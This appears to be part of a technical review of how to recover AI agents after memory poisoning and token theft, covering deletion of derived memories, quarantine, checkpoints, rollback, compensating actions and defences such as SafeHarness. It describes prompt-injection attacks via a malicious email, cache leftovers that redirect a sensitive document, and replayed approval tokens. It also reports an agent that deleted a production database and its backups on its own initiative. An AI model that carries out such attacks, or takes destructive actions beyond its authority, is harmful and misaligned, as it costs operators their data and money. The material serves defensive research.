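Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, call the full set the closure of the source. For a source s,

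Cl(s) = {s} ∪ {every item that has s among its ancestors}

In this example, the closure of A contains all six items. An investigator can identify them only if the system recorded what each item came from.

Much of the evidence on deletion comes from privacy research, where the goal is to make a secret unrecoverable. A poisoned memory only has to stop influencing the agent, so some leftover data matters less. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of the memory system Mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories in a separate history table. This is bad for privacy, but the table could help an investigator and does no further harm as long as the harness never retrieves from it. A summary of a deleted memory that the agent can still read is a problem for both privacy and poisoning.

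*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with a memory that contained a secret and a summary repeating it. After the researchers deleted the original record, one direct question still recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. When they also removed or rebuilt every summary made from that record, recovery fell to zero, the same rate as when the memory had never contained the secret.

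The summaries were the original records joined together, so they were certain to contain the secret. The zero result also depended on a complete record of each summary's sources. In another test, Saleh and colleagues stored a secret only as separate parts, with a public rule for combining them. Three small models reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases. A search for the full false account number could likewise miss an entry that contains half of it.

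Deleting a record and everything derived from it may not remove all related information. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts about users. Deleting a user's disclosure of a fact, along with everything the system had derived from it, lowered the share of questions the assistant answered correctly by 12–50 percentage points. But 85–99% of the facts could still be recovered from indirect evidence elsewhere in memory when a reader was given that evidence directly. A user's real habits leave more traces than one malicious email does, but an attacker can send several emails, so the investigator should look for other entries from the same sender as well as anything derived from the first email.

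### Skills that descend from bad skills

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent learns new skills while using old ones that contain accidental faults. Over five rounds of programming and system tasks, the agent's library grew to 179 skills. The agent's success rate rose to 62.3% in the third round, then fell to 50.0% in the fifth.

| Cleanup after the fifth round | Success rate recovered, out of the 12.3 points lost |
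|---|---|
| Remove the 8 harmful source skills | 1.7 points |
| Remove those skills and all their descendants | 6.7 points |

One faulty skill for resolving conflicts in code had produced two more for related tasks. Removing the first left the other two in place, and the agent kept failing four of seven related test tasks.

The test used only 50 tasks, so each success rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the size of the recovery is uncertain. The direction of the result makes sense, because a descendant can repeat a bad method without mentioning the skill it came from. The fuller cleanup also used a record of which skills the agent had in its context when it wrote each new one, which Shang and colleagues say existing skill libraries do not keep. Adding this information to the write record would take little effort, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

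### How much legitimate memory is lost

The safest rule is to record everything in the model's context when it wrote an entry as an ancestor of that entry. If the assistant summarizes a day with 40 emails, all 40 are ancestors of the summary, and deleting any one of them means deleting the whole summary. Information-flow labels spread in the same way, which is a drawback of using them.

Suppose each entry comes from f messages and the owner deletes a random share p of all messages. An entry survives only if none of its sources is among them, so the share of entries lost is

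1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

With p at 1%, this gives about 4% for entries made from four messages and 63% for entries made from 100. Ameur and colleagues found similar results in tests on ten long conversations. Deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of derived memories when the model wrote them from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarized whole sessions and also read its earlier summaries.

Deleting memories can make the agent's answers worse. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that after deletion, the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 when the agent stored session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when it stored four-message entries. Small entries are therefore much easier to repair, and in this test the agent also answered better with them before any deletion.

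The owner can recover most of what is lost by having the model rewrite the affected entries from the surviving messages, which takes one model call for each affected session or group of messages. Recording only the most likely parents would also reduce the loss, but could miss a detail that the model took from another message.

One malicious email is far less than 1% of a year's mail, so the office would normally lose much less than these figures. The exception is an assistant that reads its old summaries whenever it writes a new one, because almost everything written after day 0 could then count as a descendant.

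Deleting the wrong memories can also make an agent less safe. Tan and colleagues warn that auditing may remove harmless but unusual memories. These could include the details of a genuine new supplier or a rule that the manager mentioned once, such as checking every change of bank account by phone, and losing that rule would make the next attack easier.

### Quarantine

A harness can keep a suspicious entry but stop retrieving it. If the suspicion proves wrong, the owner can restore the entry, and the investigator can still replay the harmful event with it. Permanent deletion rules out both. Ameur and colleagues' own system encrypts every memory so that destroying one source's key makes every memory derived from that source unreadable, even in backups. This works well for a user who wants a secret erased, but on day 45 it would destroy evidence the investigator needs.

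Several existing systems withhold memories or skills from an agent without deleting them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, which keeps every version of a memory for auditing but leaves outdated versions out of searches unless someone asks for them. If someone deletes a record of past work that a skill relies on, Zep Agent Skills removes the skill from search until it is repaired. Shang and colleagues withhold skills before any harm occurs, storing each new one where the agent can't see it until it passes a series of tests.

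Quarantine works only if the harness blocks every route to the entry, including the search index, files that load in every session, and any tool that lets the agent request old versions. Lowering the entry's rank in search results is not enough, because the right request can still retrieve it. The harness must also quarantine the entry's descendants, at least until someone has checked them.

The investigator can then rerun the day-20 request, with payments still disconnected, and check whether the assistant chooses the right account. Trying a few different wordings would improve the test. It could still miss an entry triggered by another subject, so the investigator should also search the stored text directly.

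Quarantined entries may contain personal information, so the company may not be able to keep them forever. When it deletes them, it can keep a record of which items depended on which, without their text. That record would still help identify a forgotten copy that turns up later.

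## What can be rolled back after a compromise, and what cannot?

Tracing everything derived from a poisoned entry takes time, and an investigator may miss something. On day 45 the company could instead restore the assistant from a checkpoint made before the attacker's email arrived. That would remove the false account number and everything derived from it, including copies that nobody has found. It would also erase 45 days of legitimate memories, and it would not recover the money.

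### What a checkpoint covers

An agent keeps its state in several systems, and most checkpoints cover only some of them. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) sorts 12 checkpoint systems by what they save. Some save the harness's records, such as the conversation and the list of finished steps. Others save the files in a project folder. The broadest save a whole virtual machine, including its running programs, but none of the 12 systems reverses changes to the outside world.

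| Layer | Does a checkpoint restore it? | What the owner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Usually | Make sure no cached copy survives |
| Files | Only in the folders it covers | Check which files it skips |
| Long-term memory | Only if it includes the memory store | Restore the search index as well |
| Cached model state | Often not | Rebuild the cache or start a new session |
| Credentials | Only the agent's own copies | Revoke and replace them at the issuer |
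| External effects | No | Offset them with new actions, where possible |

Products differ in what they save and can restore. LangGraph saves the conversation and intermediate results after every step but doesn't save files. Hermes saves project files, except those over 10 MB, and rolls back only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes for agents, saves a sandbox's files and running programs together. But if a separate hosted service holds the agent's long-term memory, even a snapshot of the whole sandbox doesn't include it.

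Old memory may also be incompatible with newer software. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure, with a recovery package that can include the old settings, the tool versions and details of the memory format. The company may have updated its assistant several times in 45 days, so a copy of the notes alone might not be enough.

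Restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's old copies of its tokens, but the issuer decides which of them still work. A rollback can also leave an extra credential behind. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent obtains a new key from a cloud service and crashes before recording it. After the restore, the agent asks again and gets a second key. The first key stays active, but the agent has no record of it, so nobody knows to cancel it.

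### Deleted text that survives in a cache

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026), a review of agent harnesses, includes the model server's cache among the layers that a complete rollback must clean up. The server can save time by keeping in this cache the results of its calculations on text the model has already processed. If the harness deletes some of that text from the conversation but keeps using the same cache, the deleted text can still influence the model.

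*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, August 2026) reports that leftover cached state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. In each case, the model processed attacker-controlled text in a step that the application then rejected and removed from the conversation. The agent then had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. In 25 cases it sent the document to the attacker instead, although the request no longer contained any of the attacker's text. When Zhang and Yang rebuilt the cache from the cleaned conversation, no document went to the attacker.

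The overall rate was 40%, but the models differed widely. Zhang and Yang tested seven open-weight models, with nine cases for each. Two models sent the document to the attacker every time, one did so six times, one did so once, and three never did. An instruction to distrust rejected content reduced the count on five of the models from 25 to 14 out of 45. LangGraph's built-in rollback function correctly removed the text from the saved conversation, but the cache still held it, and the models again sent the document in 25 of 45 cases.

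The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache after the rollback. Many servers are not affected because they reuse cached results only for text that also appears in the new request. Zhang and Yang could not tell how the hidden caches of commercial providers behave.

On day 45, the company can avoid this problem by starting a new session with no earlier cache. The risk is greater when a harness automatically rolls back a minute after the agent opens a suspicious email, then continues the same session.

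### Which checkpoint to choose

Suppose the assistant saves m legitimate memories a day. If the company discovers the compromise on day D and restores a checkpoint from day c, it loses

m × (D − c)

If an agent stores 30 memories a day, rolling it back from day 45 to day 0 loses 30 × 45 = 1,350 memories. Restoring a later checkpoint loses fewer, but that checkpoint contains the poisoned entry.

| Checkpoint | Legitimate memories lost | Is the poisoned entry gone? |
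|---|---|---|
| Day 0, just before the email | 1,350 | Yes |
| Day 15 | 900 | No |
| Day 19, the day before the payment | 780 | No |

If the company keeps checkpoints for only 30 days, the oldest one available on day 45 is from day 15, and no clean one remains. Restoring the day-15 checkpoint would erase 900 memories and leave the false account number in place.

A clean checkpoint survives only if the company keeps checkpoints for at least as long as the dwell time. The Drift intrusion went undetected for 151 days, which would require about five months of checkpoints, though not all of them have to be daily. If the company kept daily checkpoints for a month and one every 30 days before that, the latest clean one could be up to 30 days older than the email. The company would then lose between 1,350 and 2,250 memories, but it would still have a clean copy.

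Default settings may not keep checkpoints long enough. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph sets no limit on its checkpoint history, but Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. Hermes can create a checkpoint in every turn that changes files, so one busy day could delete all the older ones.

The company also has to know when the compromise began. The first visible harm was the payment on day 20. An investigator who took the payment as the start would restore the memory from day 19, which would bring back the poisoned entry. First estimates can be very wrong. In the Vercel case, Trend Micro changed its estimate of the start date by about 20 months.

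The company could combine a full rollback with selective removal by restoring the day-0 memory and then copying back later entries that don't derive from the email. If it has no record of where entries came from, a person could read all 1,350 in under four hours at ten seconds each. But a false account number looks much like a real one, so they would have to check payment details against another source.

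### Repeated payments and revived approvals

After the assistant is rolled back to day 0, it has no memory of the invoices it paid after that day. If one of them still appears as an open task, the assistant may pay it again.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested a short version of this problem in *ACRFence* (March 2026). They connected Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank and set each checkpoint just before a payment. All 10 restores led to a second payment, while 10 runs without a restore produced no duplicates.

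The agent's requests got past the bank's check for duplicates. Payment services commonly ask the sender to attach a unique reference to each request, and they don't pay again if the same reference arrives twice. This works for ordinary software, which can store the reference and resend it after a crash. After a restore, however, the agent's model rewrites the request and generates a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model to always give its most likely answer doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the processor can change the output.

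Ten runs with one small model can't give a precise rate, but the problem is not limited to that set-up. Zheng and colleagues found user reports of repeated actions or similar side effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. An attacker could also cause the repeat deliberately. A payee who controls a service that the agent contacts after paying could make that service fail, which can trigger an automatic restore and lead the agent to repeat the payment.

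A restore can also revive a used approval. In the second test, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives an approval token that should work once. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment before it used the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The server accepted the used token in 2 of 2 tries when it kept no record of use, and rejected it when it kept a record. Two tries are too few to estimate a rate, but the result follows from the design, because a server without such a record has no way to distinguish a second use from a first.

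Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, which would log every irreversible action outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the payee and amount matched an earlier payment, the agent would receive the earlier result without paying again. If they differed, ACRFence would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers had not yet built it, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a request or be manipulated by an attacker.

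For many payments, the harness could solve the problem without a second model by choosing the reference itself. Jarmak describes a design that records the intended action and its identifier before the agent acts, so that a retry uses the same identifier. The office's harness could build the identifier from the supplier's name and the invoice number. The harness would have to keep the record outside the checkpoint, or the restore would erase it. Shah and Kathrotia likewise recommend keeping approvals outside the prompt, together with a count of how often the agent has used each one.

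### When only part of the state goes back

Rolling back to a checkpoint can restore everything that was saved and still leave the agent in a dangerous state. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Hermes. The agent removed malicious code from a project, scanned the clean files and recorded that they had passed. A rollback then restored the malicious files but left the scan result in place, and the agent released the project as safe.

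Wu and colleagues measured how common such mismatches are by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, all with the model DeepSeek-v4. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each of the 1,735 runs and looked for five kinds of failure. Some runs had more than one kind.

| What went wrong after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint had missed internal state that the task depended on | 67.2% |
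| The restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| Something outside had changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| The model chose differently when it repeated the work | 67.7% |
| The agent had lost its record of an external effect | 2.3% |

The study counted hazards, meaning any mismatch in state that could change the outcome of the task, rather than successful attacks. The researchers built attacks for a sample of 30 hazards, and all 30 worked. The 2.3% for external effects is low because few of the tasks used outside services. An assistant that sends email and requests payments all day would be much more exposed.

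E2B had no failures of the first two kinds, because its snapshots capture a sandbox's files and running programs at the same moment. This is a good reason to prefer broad snapshots, although they can't undo changes outside the sandbox.

Choosing when to save a checkpoint isn't enough to protect external effects such as payments. If the agent pays before saving, a crash between the two steps can lead to a second payment. If it saves first, the restored agent may treat the payment as made when it wasn't. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, causing a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Because the researchers deliberately timed the failures to cause problems, these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. Preventing it requires help from the outside service,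 which could, for example, recognize a repeated request.

### AgentRewind and recovery from mistakes

The best evidence that rollback can help comes from tests on ordinary mistakes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system that saves the conversation and the working files together each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier checkpoint of its choice, with a note about what it tried and why that failed.

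Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had failed repeatedly and let the agent try again from the same point in each. The agent completed 30% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 8% when it carried on without it.

They also ran GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, with and without each part of the system.

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rewinding | 62.2% |
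| Rewind the conversation and files, and keep a note | 87.8% |
| The same, without rewinding the files | 43.9% |
| The same, without rewinding the conversation | 65.9% |
| The same, without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the conversation but not the files gave a worse result than not rewinding at all. It left the agent with a conversation that no longer matched its files, similar to the mismatch in the Hermes example.

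These results may not carry over to a compromised agent. In the tests, the agent received feedback when its work failed, including which requirement it had missed first, but the office assistant had no sign that it had paid the wrong account. AgentRewind also lets the agent choose the checkpoint and write the note. If an attacker is steering the agent, the attacker's text could return to the restored conversation through that note. After a compromise, a person should choose the checkpoint and write any note. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services.

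### Refunds and other compensating actions

The usual way to deal with an external effect is to take a compensating action, which offsets the original one. A refund offsets a payment, a cancellation offsets a booking, and a correction can limit the harm from a misleading email.

Database engineers use a method called a saga to organize these actions. The developer defines a reverse step for each step of a job. If the job fails, the software runs the reverse steps for the completed steps, starting with the latest. For example, if an assistant books a room and orders catering but then can't send the invitations, it would cancel the catering first and then the room.

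Ding and colleagues point out that this assumes that a reverse step exists and that the original state can be reconstructed. Even a successful reversal may be incomplete, since the caterer may charge a fee. A supplier who was paid twice will probably return the extra payment. The owner of the false account on day 20 probably won't return the money, so the company would have to ask its bank to recover it, and the bank might fail.

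A refund request is also an external action, so it can go wrong in the same ways as the payment. The agent could send it again after a crash, or an attacker who still controls the agent could redirect it. The company should cut off the agent's access and then have a person handle the request.

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) examined 38 coding harnesses and agent runtimes in November and found none that offered compensation, meaning follow-up actions that undo or offset what an agent has done. Langflow and Letta came closest, but they only clean up their own writes when a later step fails. Three of 12 research systems had tested compensation, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using it in real work.

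Prevention matters more for actions that nobody can reverse. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* advises developers to identify these actions in advance and apply stricter controls to them. One such control is holding an email or payment for checking before it is sent, and Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which such holds reduced irreversible mistakes. The delay helps only if the check can catch the problem. A one-day hold on the day-20 payment would have achieved nothing if nobody compared the account number with the supplier's real one.

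### Backups that the agent cannot reach

A checkpoint is useless if the agent can delete it. This can happen through an error, without an attack, as it did at PocketOS. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This also deleted the backups attached to that volume, and the agent didn't have to confirm anything first.

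The company recovered its data, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

According to Jarmak, the weakness was that one credential gave access to both the database and its backup. The operator thought of the backup as a safety copy, but the permission system did not protect it separately from the database.

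A separate recovery system would keep the office assistant's checkpoints in an account that none of the assistant's tokens can open. The harness could send new checkpoints there but not change or delete old ones, and only a person could restore them. The company can test the separation by trying to delete a dummy checkpoint with the assistant's credentials, which should fail.

A rollback should also leave the audit logs intact. Otherwise, returning to day 0 would erase the evidence of what the assistant did on day 20.

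Separate storage protects checkpoints from deletion but doesn't keep poisoned memories out of them. Every backup made after day 0 will contain the false account number, so the company also needs to keep some checkpoints for a long time.

### How well rollback works in practice

Ding and colleagues' survey found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. Probably even fewer address external effects, which are the hardest to undo, because the count also includes ways to revert a stored fact or undo a half-finished task. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it required. The survey dates from June, two months before AgentRewind reported success rates for recovery from mistakes.

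Rollback is far more common in products than in the research literature. Hapuarachchi found that 34 of the 38 harnesses and runtimes had at least a documented way to undo changes to the agent's own state. Hapuarachchi also collected 128 public reports of recovery features in real use, covering rollback, resuming from a checkpoint, human approval, logs and others. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one, 45 described a failure, and 10 were unclear.

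Rollback fully recovered the work in 1 of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in 1 of 27. In one case, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. In another, Kilo Code's revert function undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents.

These figures are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users came from GitHub's issue pages, where people mostly write when something has broken. AI models did the initial labeling of the reports, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

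Logs had the best results. Of 25 reports about them, 7 described a full recovery and none described an outright failure, because people could use the log to work out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

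## How do the measures compare against the same attack?

This section compares dividing memory, narrowing credentials and rolling back by applying each to the office example. The comparison is based on stated assumptions, not measurements, and a different attack could change the ranking.

### The assumptions

- On day 0 the assistant takes a false account number for an existing supplier from the attacker's email and stores it. It also copies the number to a team notebook that two colleagues' assistants read.
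- On day 20 the manager asks the assistant to pay that supplier $400. If the harness retrieves the false number, the assistant uses it.
- Also on day 20, the attacker steals a copy of the assistant's email token from a log. This theft doesn't depend on the false memory.
- The company discovers both problems on day 45, and uses only the clean-up that its measures provide. With no measures, it deletes the one false entry it has found. A real company would probably do more, but this keeps the effects separate.
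- Without special measures, the assistant has a single memory and no checkpoints. Its tokens are broad and don't expire, and every session has all of them.

Each measure works as designed. Divided memory keeps everything learned from outside email in a separate store, which only email sessions can search and which never feeds the team notebook. Narrow credentials each last 15 minutes and cover one kind of task. The email token can only read, and the payment token can pay only accounts in the supplier register, up to $500 a day. For rollback, the company has a checkpoint of the memory from just before the attacker's email, stored where the assistant can't reach it.

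### Five versions of the same attack

With no measures in place, the session that reads the attacker's email on day 0 also holds the payment and code tokens, so instructions hidden in the email could already reach everything. On day 20 the assistant sends $400 to the attacker, and the thief starts reading the manager's mail. By day 45 the thief has had access for 25 days. Deleting the false entry leaves the copy in the notebook, and the stolen token still works.

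Dividing the memory doesn't limit what the assistant can do while it reads the email on day 0, because it only controls what later sessions can retrieve. On day 20 the payment session can't find the false number, so the assistant pays the account in the supplier register. The thief still gets into the mailbox. On day 45 the false number is still in the email store and could have ended up in a reply to a customer. The company can clear that store, but doing so doesn't disable the token.

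With narrow credentials, the day-0 session has only a read-only email token, so the attacker's text can't trigger a payment. On day 20 the assistant tries to pay the false account, but the payment service refuses. The stolen email token works for 15 minutes at most. If somebody looked into the refused payment, the company could discover the attack 25 days earlier. Otherwise the false entry is still in memory and in the notebook on day 45. Canceling the assistant's tokens removes neither copy, and a colleague's assistant with a broader token could still pay the attacker.

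Rollback changes nothing until day 45, when the restore removes the false number from the assistant's memory, along with 1,350 legitimate memories. The false number remains in the notebook, the money is still gone, and the thief can still read the mail. The restored assistant may also repeat payments it no longer remembers.

With all three measures, the assistant pays the right account on day 20, and the thief has access for at most 15 minutes. On day 45, the company can restore the email store alone. If 10 of the assistant's 30 daily memories come from outside email, it loses 10 × 45 = 450 memories instead of 1,350. Nobody can undo the theft of mail the thief read, or a payment the manager made by hand after the assistant quoted the false number.

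| Measures | Reach | Duration | Spread | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All mail, code and payments | The stolen token and the notebook copy outlast the clean-up | Two colleagues' assistants | Company deletes one entry; money and privacy lost |
| Divided memory | Everything on day 0, mostly email afterwards | False entry 45 days; token outlasts the clean-up | None | Company can clear one store; privacy lost |
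| Narrow credentials | Reading mail; small payments to registered suppliers | Token 15 minutes at most; false entry outlasts the clean-up | Two colleagues' assistants | No money lost, but false entry remains |
| Rollback | All mail, code and payments | False entry 45 days; token and notebook copy outlast the clean-up | Two colleagues' assistants | Memory restored, 1,350 entries lost; money and privacy lost |
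| All three | Reading mail; small payments to registered suppliers | Token 15 minutes at most; false entry 45 days | None | Email memory restored, 450 entries lost; stolen mail not recoverable |

In this example, narrow credentials do the most to prevent a loss, and divided memory does the most to prevent spread. Narrow credentials stop the day-20 payment only if the payment service can tell registered accounts from new ones. If it offers only a single scope for all payments, the payment goes through, and divided memory becomes the better protection. Dividing memory also makes the assistant less useful. In the Trojan Hippo tests, the strict version stopped the assistant from replying to email it had just read.

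The measures can also interfere with each other. If the company narrows only the credentials, the refused payment on day 20 gives it a warning. If it also divides the memory, the assistant never requests the wrong account, so the company doesn't get that warning. The damage is smaller, but the false entry may go undetected for longer.

### What to do first on day 45

The company should stop the agent, revoke its credentials, preserve the evidence, clean or restore its state, and only then issue new credentials. This order follows from how tokens and stored memories work, but no experiment has compared it with the alternatives here.

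1. **Stop the agent.** This includes scheduled runs, queued jobs and hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically at set points. Restarting isn't enough. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. After a user approved an ordinary software installation, the attacker's content reached the agent's memory, its global hooks and its system prompt, and it survived reboots and moves to other projects. Anthropic has since removed user memories from the system prompt, which closed that particular route.
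2. **Revoke the credentials.** This covers refresh tokens, API keys and anything else the agent could read. It helps if the agent has an identity of its own. Velida, in *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents*, describes a health-tracking agent whose developer can disable its identity without shutting down the rest of the application. Descope, which sells identity software, warns that organizations rarely have a quick built-in way to do this.
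3. **Preserve the evidence.** The company should copy the memory, logs and checkpoints before anyone edits them.
4. **Clean or restore the state.** In the office, this includes the team notebook and any skills that derive from the false entry.
5. **Issue new credentials.** The new tokens should be narrower than the old ones if the old scope contributed to the damage.

The first two steps should happen within minutes of each other, and two people can do them at once. If the company knows that someone is using a stolen token, revoking it is more urgent, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the thief from using it. If the agent is in the middle of a damaging job, stopping it comes first, because some services keep accepting a revoked access token until it expires.

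Copying the evidence can take hours, so revocation should not wait for it. Noting which tokens existed and what they gave access to takes only a moment and will help the investigation. The company can't create missing records afterwards. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps. They also recommend keeping the session behind each memory for as long as the memory exists, so an investigator can still trace the memory's origin.

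Suppose the company reverses the last two steps and reconnects the assistant on the morning of day 45, planning to clean the memory that afternoon. At noon, a scheduled job retrieves the false number and requests another payment with a valid new token, causing a second loss. The company may think the thief has stolen the new token and spend the afternoon replacing credentials instead of checking the memory. Sophos, a security company, treats a poisoned memory entry as a backdoor, which is a good reason to remove it before restoring access.

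If the company instead cleans the memory but forgets to revoke the stolen email token, the assistant restarts with accurate notes while the thief keeps reading the mail. If the token also allows sending, the thief can email the assistant from the manager's account. A memory system that trusts the manager's messages could then store the new false entry as trusted, leaving the assistant worse off than on day 0.

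### SafeHarness: a tested combination

SafeHarness, a research system from April 2026, automates part of this response and combines several of the measures. It adds four layers to the agent's loop:

1. A filter looks for injected instructions in requests and tool outputs, removes them and labels the content as untrusted.
2. A verifier checks each tool call, first with fixed rules and then, for doubtful calls, with a language model. If that model is uncertain, a second question asks whether the call came from the user's intention or from an injection.
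3. A permission layer gives the agent a separate permission for each tool, which expires after 10 minutes or 50 uses. It also checks that nobody has altered the tools' descriptions.
4. A recovery layer saves a checkpoint every three steps, covering files and memory. If the verifier's last question identifies an injection, the harness restores the latest checkpoint and reduces the agent's privileges.

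The agent loses privileges one level at a time, starting with destructive tools, then network access, then the ability to run code. At the lowest level, it can only read. After five safe actions in a row, it moves back up one level.

The researchers tested the system on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of risky requests. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model now well behind the best, in its ordinary and reasoning modes. Each mode ran in three harnesses: a simple loop, an agent paired with a critic, and an agent that builds up a memory of skills. They ran each task without an attack and under five attacks: instructions added to the request, instructions in a tool's output, altered tool descriptions, a fabricated conversation history, and a combination of these.

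The table averages the results over the three harnesses and two modes. The last baseline is the researchers' own version of LlamaFirewall, which looks for known attack patterns and checks the agent's reasoning.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Attacked tasks completed safely | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 41% | 93% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 41% | 53% | 94% |
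| Filter on inputs and outputs | 48% | 46% | 93% |
| LlamaFirewall version | 47% | 46% | 93% |
| SafeHarness | 30% | 60% | 90% |

SafeHarness cut the attack success rate by about 42% compared with no protection. It did better than the other defenses, but nearly a third of attacked tasks still ended badly. Plain safety instructions did better than both of the more elaborate baselines.

The attack success rate in this study is misleading because, according to the published figures, it counts every attacked task that ended unsafely, whatever the cause. Many of the tasks are dangerous even without an attack, such as a request to delete a system folder. When there was no attack, 44% of tasks ended unsafely with no protection and 30% with SafeHarness. The attacks added about 8 percentage points to the unsafe share for the unprotected agent and almost nothing, on average, for SafeHarness. Most of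 the improvement in the table therefore comes from making the agent safer in general.

The average includes a poor result for the harness with a skill memory, the kind of agent that matters most here. Without protection, the fabricated history raised that agent's unsafe share from 48% to 71%. With SafeHarness, the share rose from 33% to 54%. SafeHarness made the agent safer overall, but it only reduced the increase caused by the fabricated history from 23 points to 21.

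Even this attack only partly tests long-term memory. The researchers inserted a false history directly into the agent's context, claiming that the user had already authorized dangerous actions, so no memory entry had to survive for weeks. They leave attacks that span several sessions to future research.

The study compares complete systems and doesn't test any with just one layer removed, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from rollback, permissions or checking. The researchers' reading of the logs gives some indication, though it can't show what would have happened without a given layer. They credit the filter and verifier with most of the improvement against injected instructions, and found that the permission layer caught altered tool descriptions. Rollbacks appeared in the runs that combined several attacks.

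The study also doesn't report how much time or cost the checks add. Fixed rules approve most safe actions without calling a model, and doubtful actions need one or two extra calls. On the harness with a critic, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 87% to 78% in the model's ordinary mode and from 91% to 84% in its reasoning mode.

Two features of the test could make the results look too good. GPT-4o-mini both helped to decide which actions SafeHarness should block and judged whether the outcomes were safe, so it could miss the same unsafe action in both roles. The simulated tools made it possible to test destructive commands, but they may not behave like real services.

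### Recovery that depends on detection

SafeHarness restores a checkpoint only after it detects an injection, which would be a serious weakness in the office example. On day 0, the attacker's email contains a believable account number, and no obviously dangerous action follows. If the filter misses the email, the account number goes into memory and every later checkpoint.

On day 20 the verifier would have to judge a payment that the manager actually requested. The supplier is real and only the account number is wrong, so the verifier could reasonably conclude that the user intended the payment. Expiring permissions don't help either, because the day-20 session starts with fresh ones and the payment only needs to use them once.

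Even with a correct verdict on day 20, this kind of rollback would not remove the day-0 entry, because the latest checkpoint would be at most three steps old and would already contain it. The harness would block the payment, restore the poisoned memory and lower the agent's privileges. The agent would start to regain those privileges after five harmless actions.

SafeHarness also doesn't roll back when the danger is obvious. If the verifier's first model clearly judges an action unsafe, SafeHarness blocks the action and reduces privileges, but only an uncertain first answer leads to the question that can trigger a rollback. A poisoned entry that causes a blatantly unsafe action could therefore stay in memory after SafeHarness blocks the action.

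SafeHarness is better suited to attacks it recognizes within a few steps. For slower attacks, the company still needs old checkpoints, records of where each entry came from, and controls that work without recognizing an attack, such as the narrow payment token.

### OWASP's guidance on memory and identity

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. The third entry, on identity and privilege abuse, covers stolen or excessive authority, and the sixth covers poisoned memory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links the sixth entry to an attack on Google's Gemini assistant.

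The two entries recommend similar measures for different kinds of state. The table draws on recommendations that Velida quotes in two articles, the second of which is *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*.

| Aim | Memory | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep things separate | Isolate users' sessions and subject areas | Give each agent its own identity, and each session its own permissions and memory |
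| Limit the time | Expire unverified memories | Issue short-lived, narrow tokens for each task |
| Check before use | Require two signs of trust before retrieving a high-impact memory | Authorize each privileged step again |
| Recover | Keep snapshots and quarantine suspect entries | Revoke access automatically when the agent is idle or behaves abnormally |
| Involve people | Review high-risk actions | Approve high-privilege or irreversible actions |

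AWS likewise advises its customers to divide memory by session and by agent. It also recommends separate agent identities and short-lived credentials. The agreement shows that these are now standard recommendations, but neither body's advice includes measurements of how much damage each one prevents.

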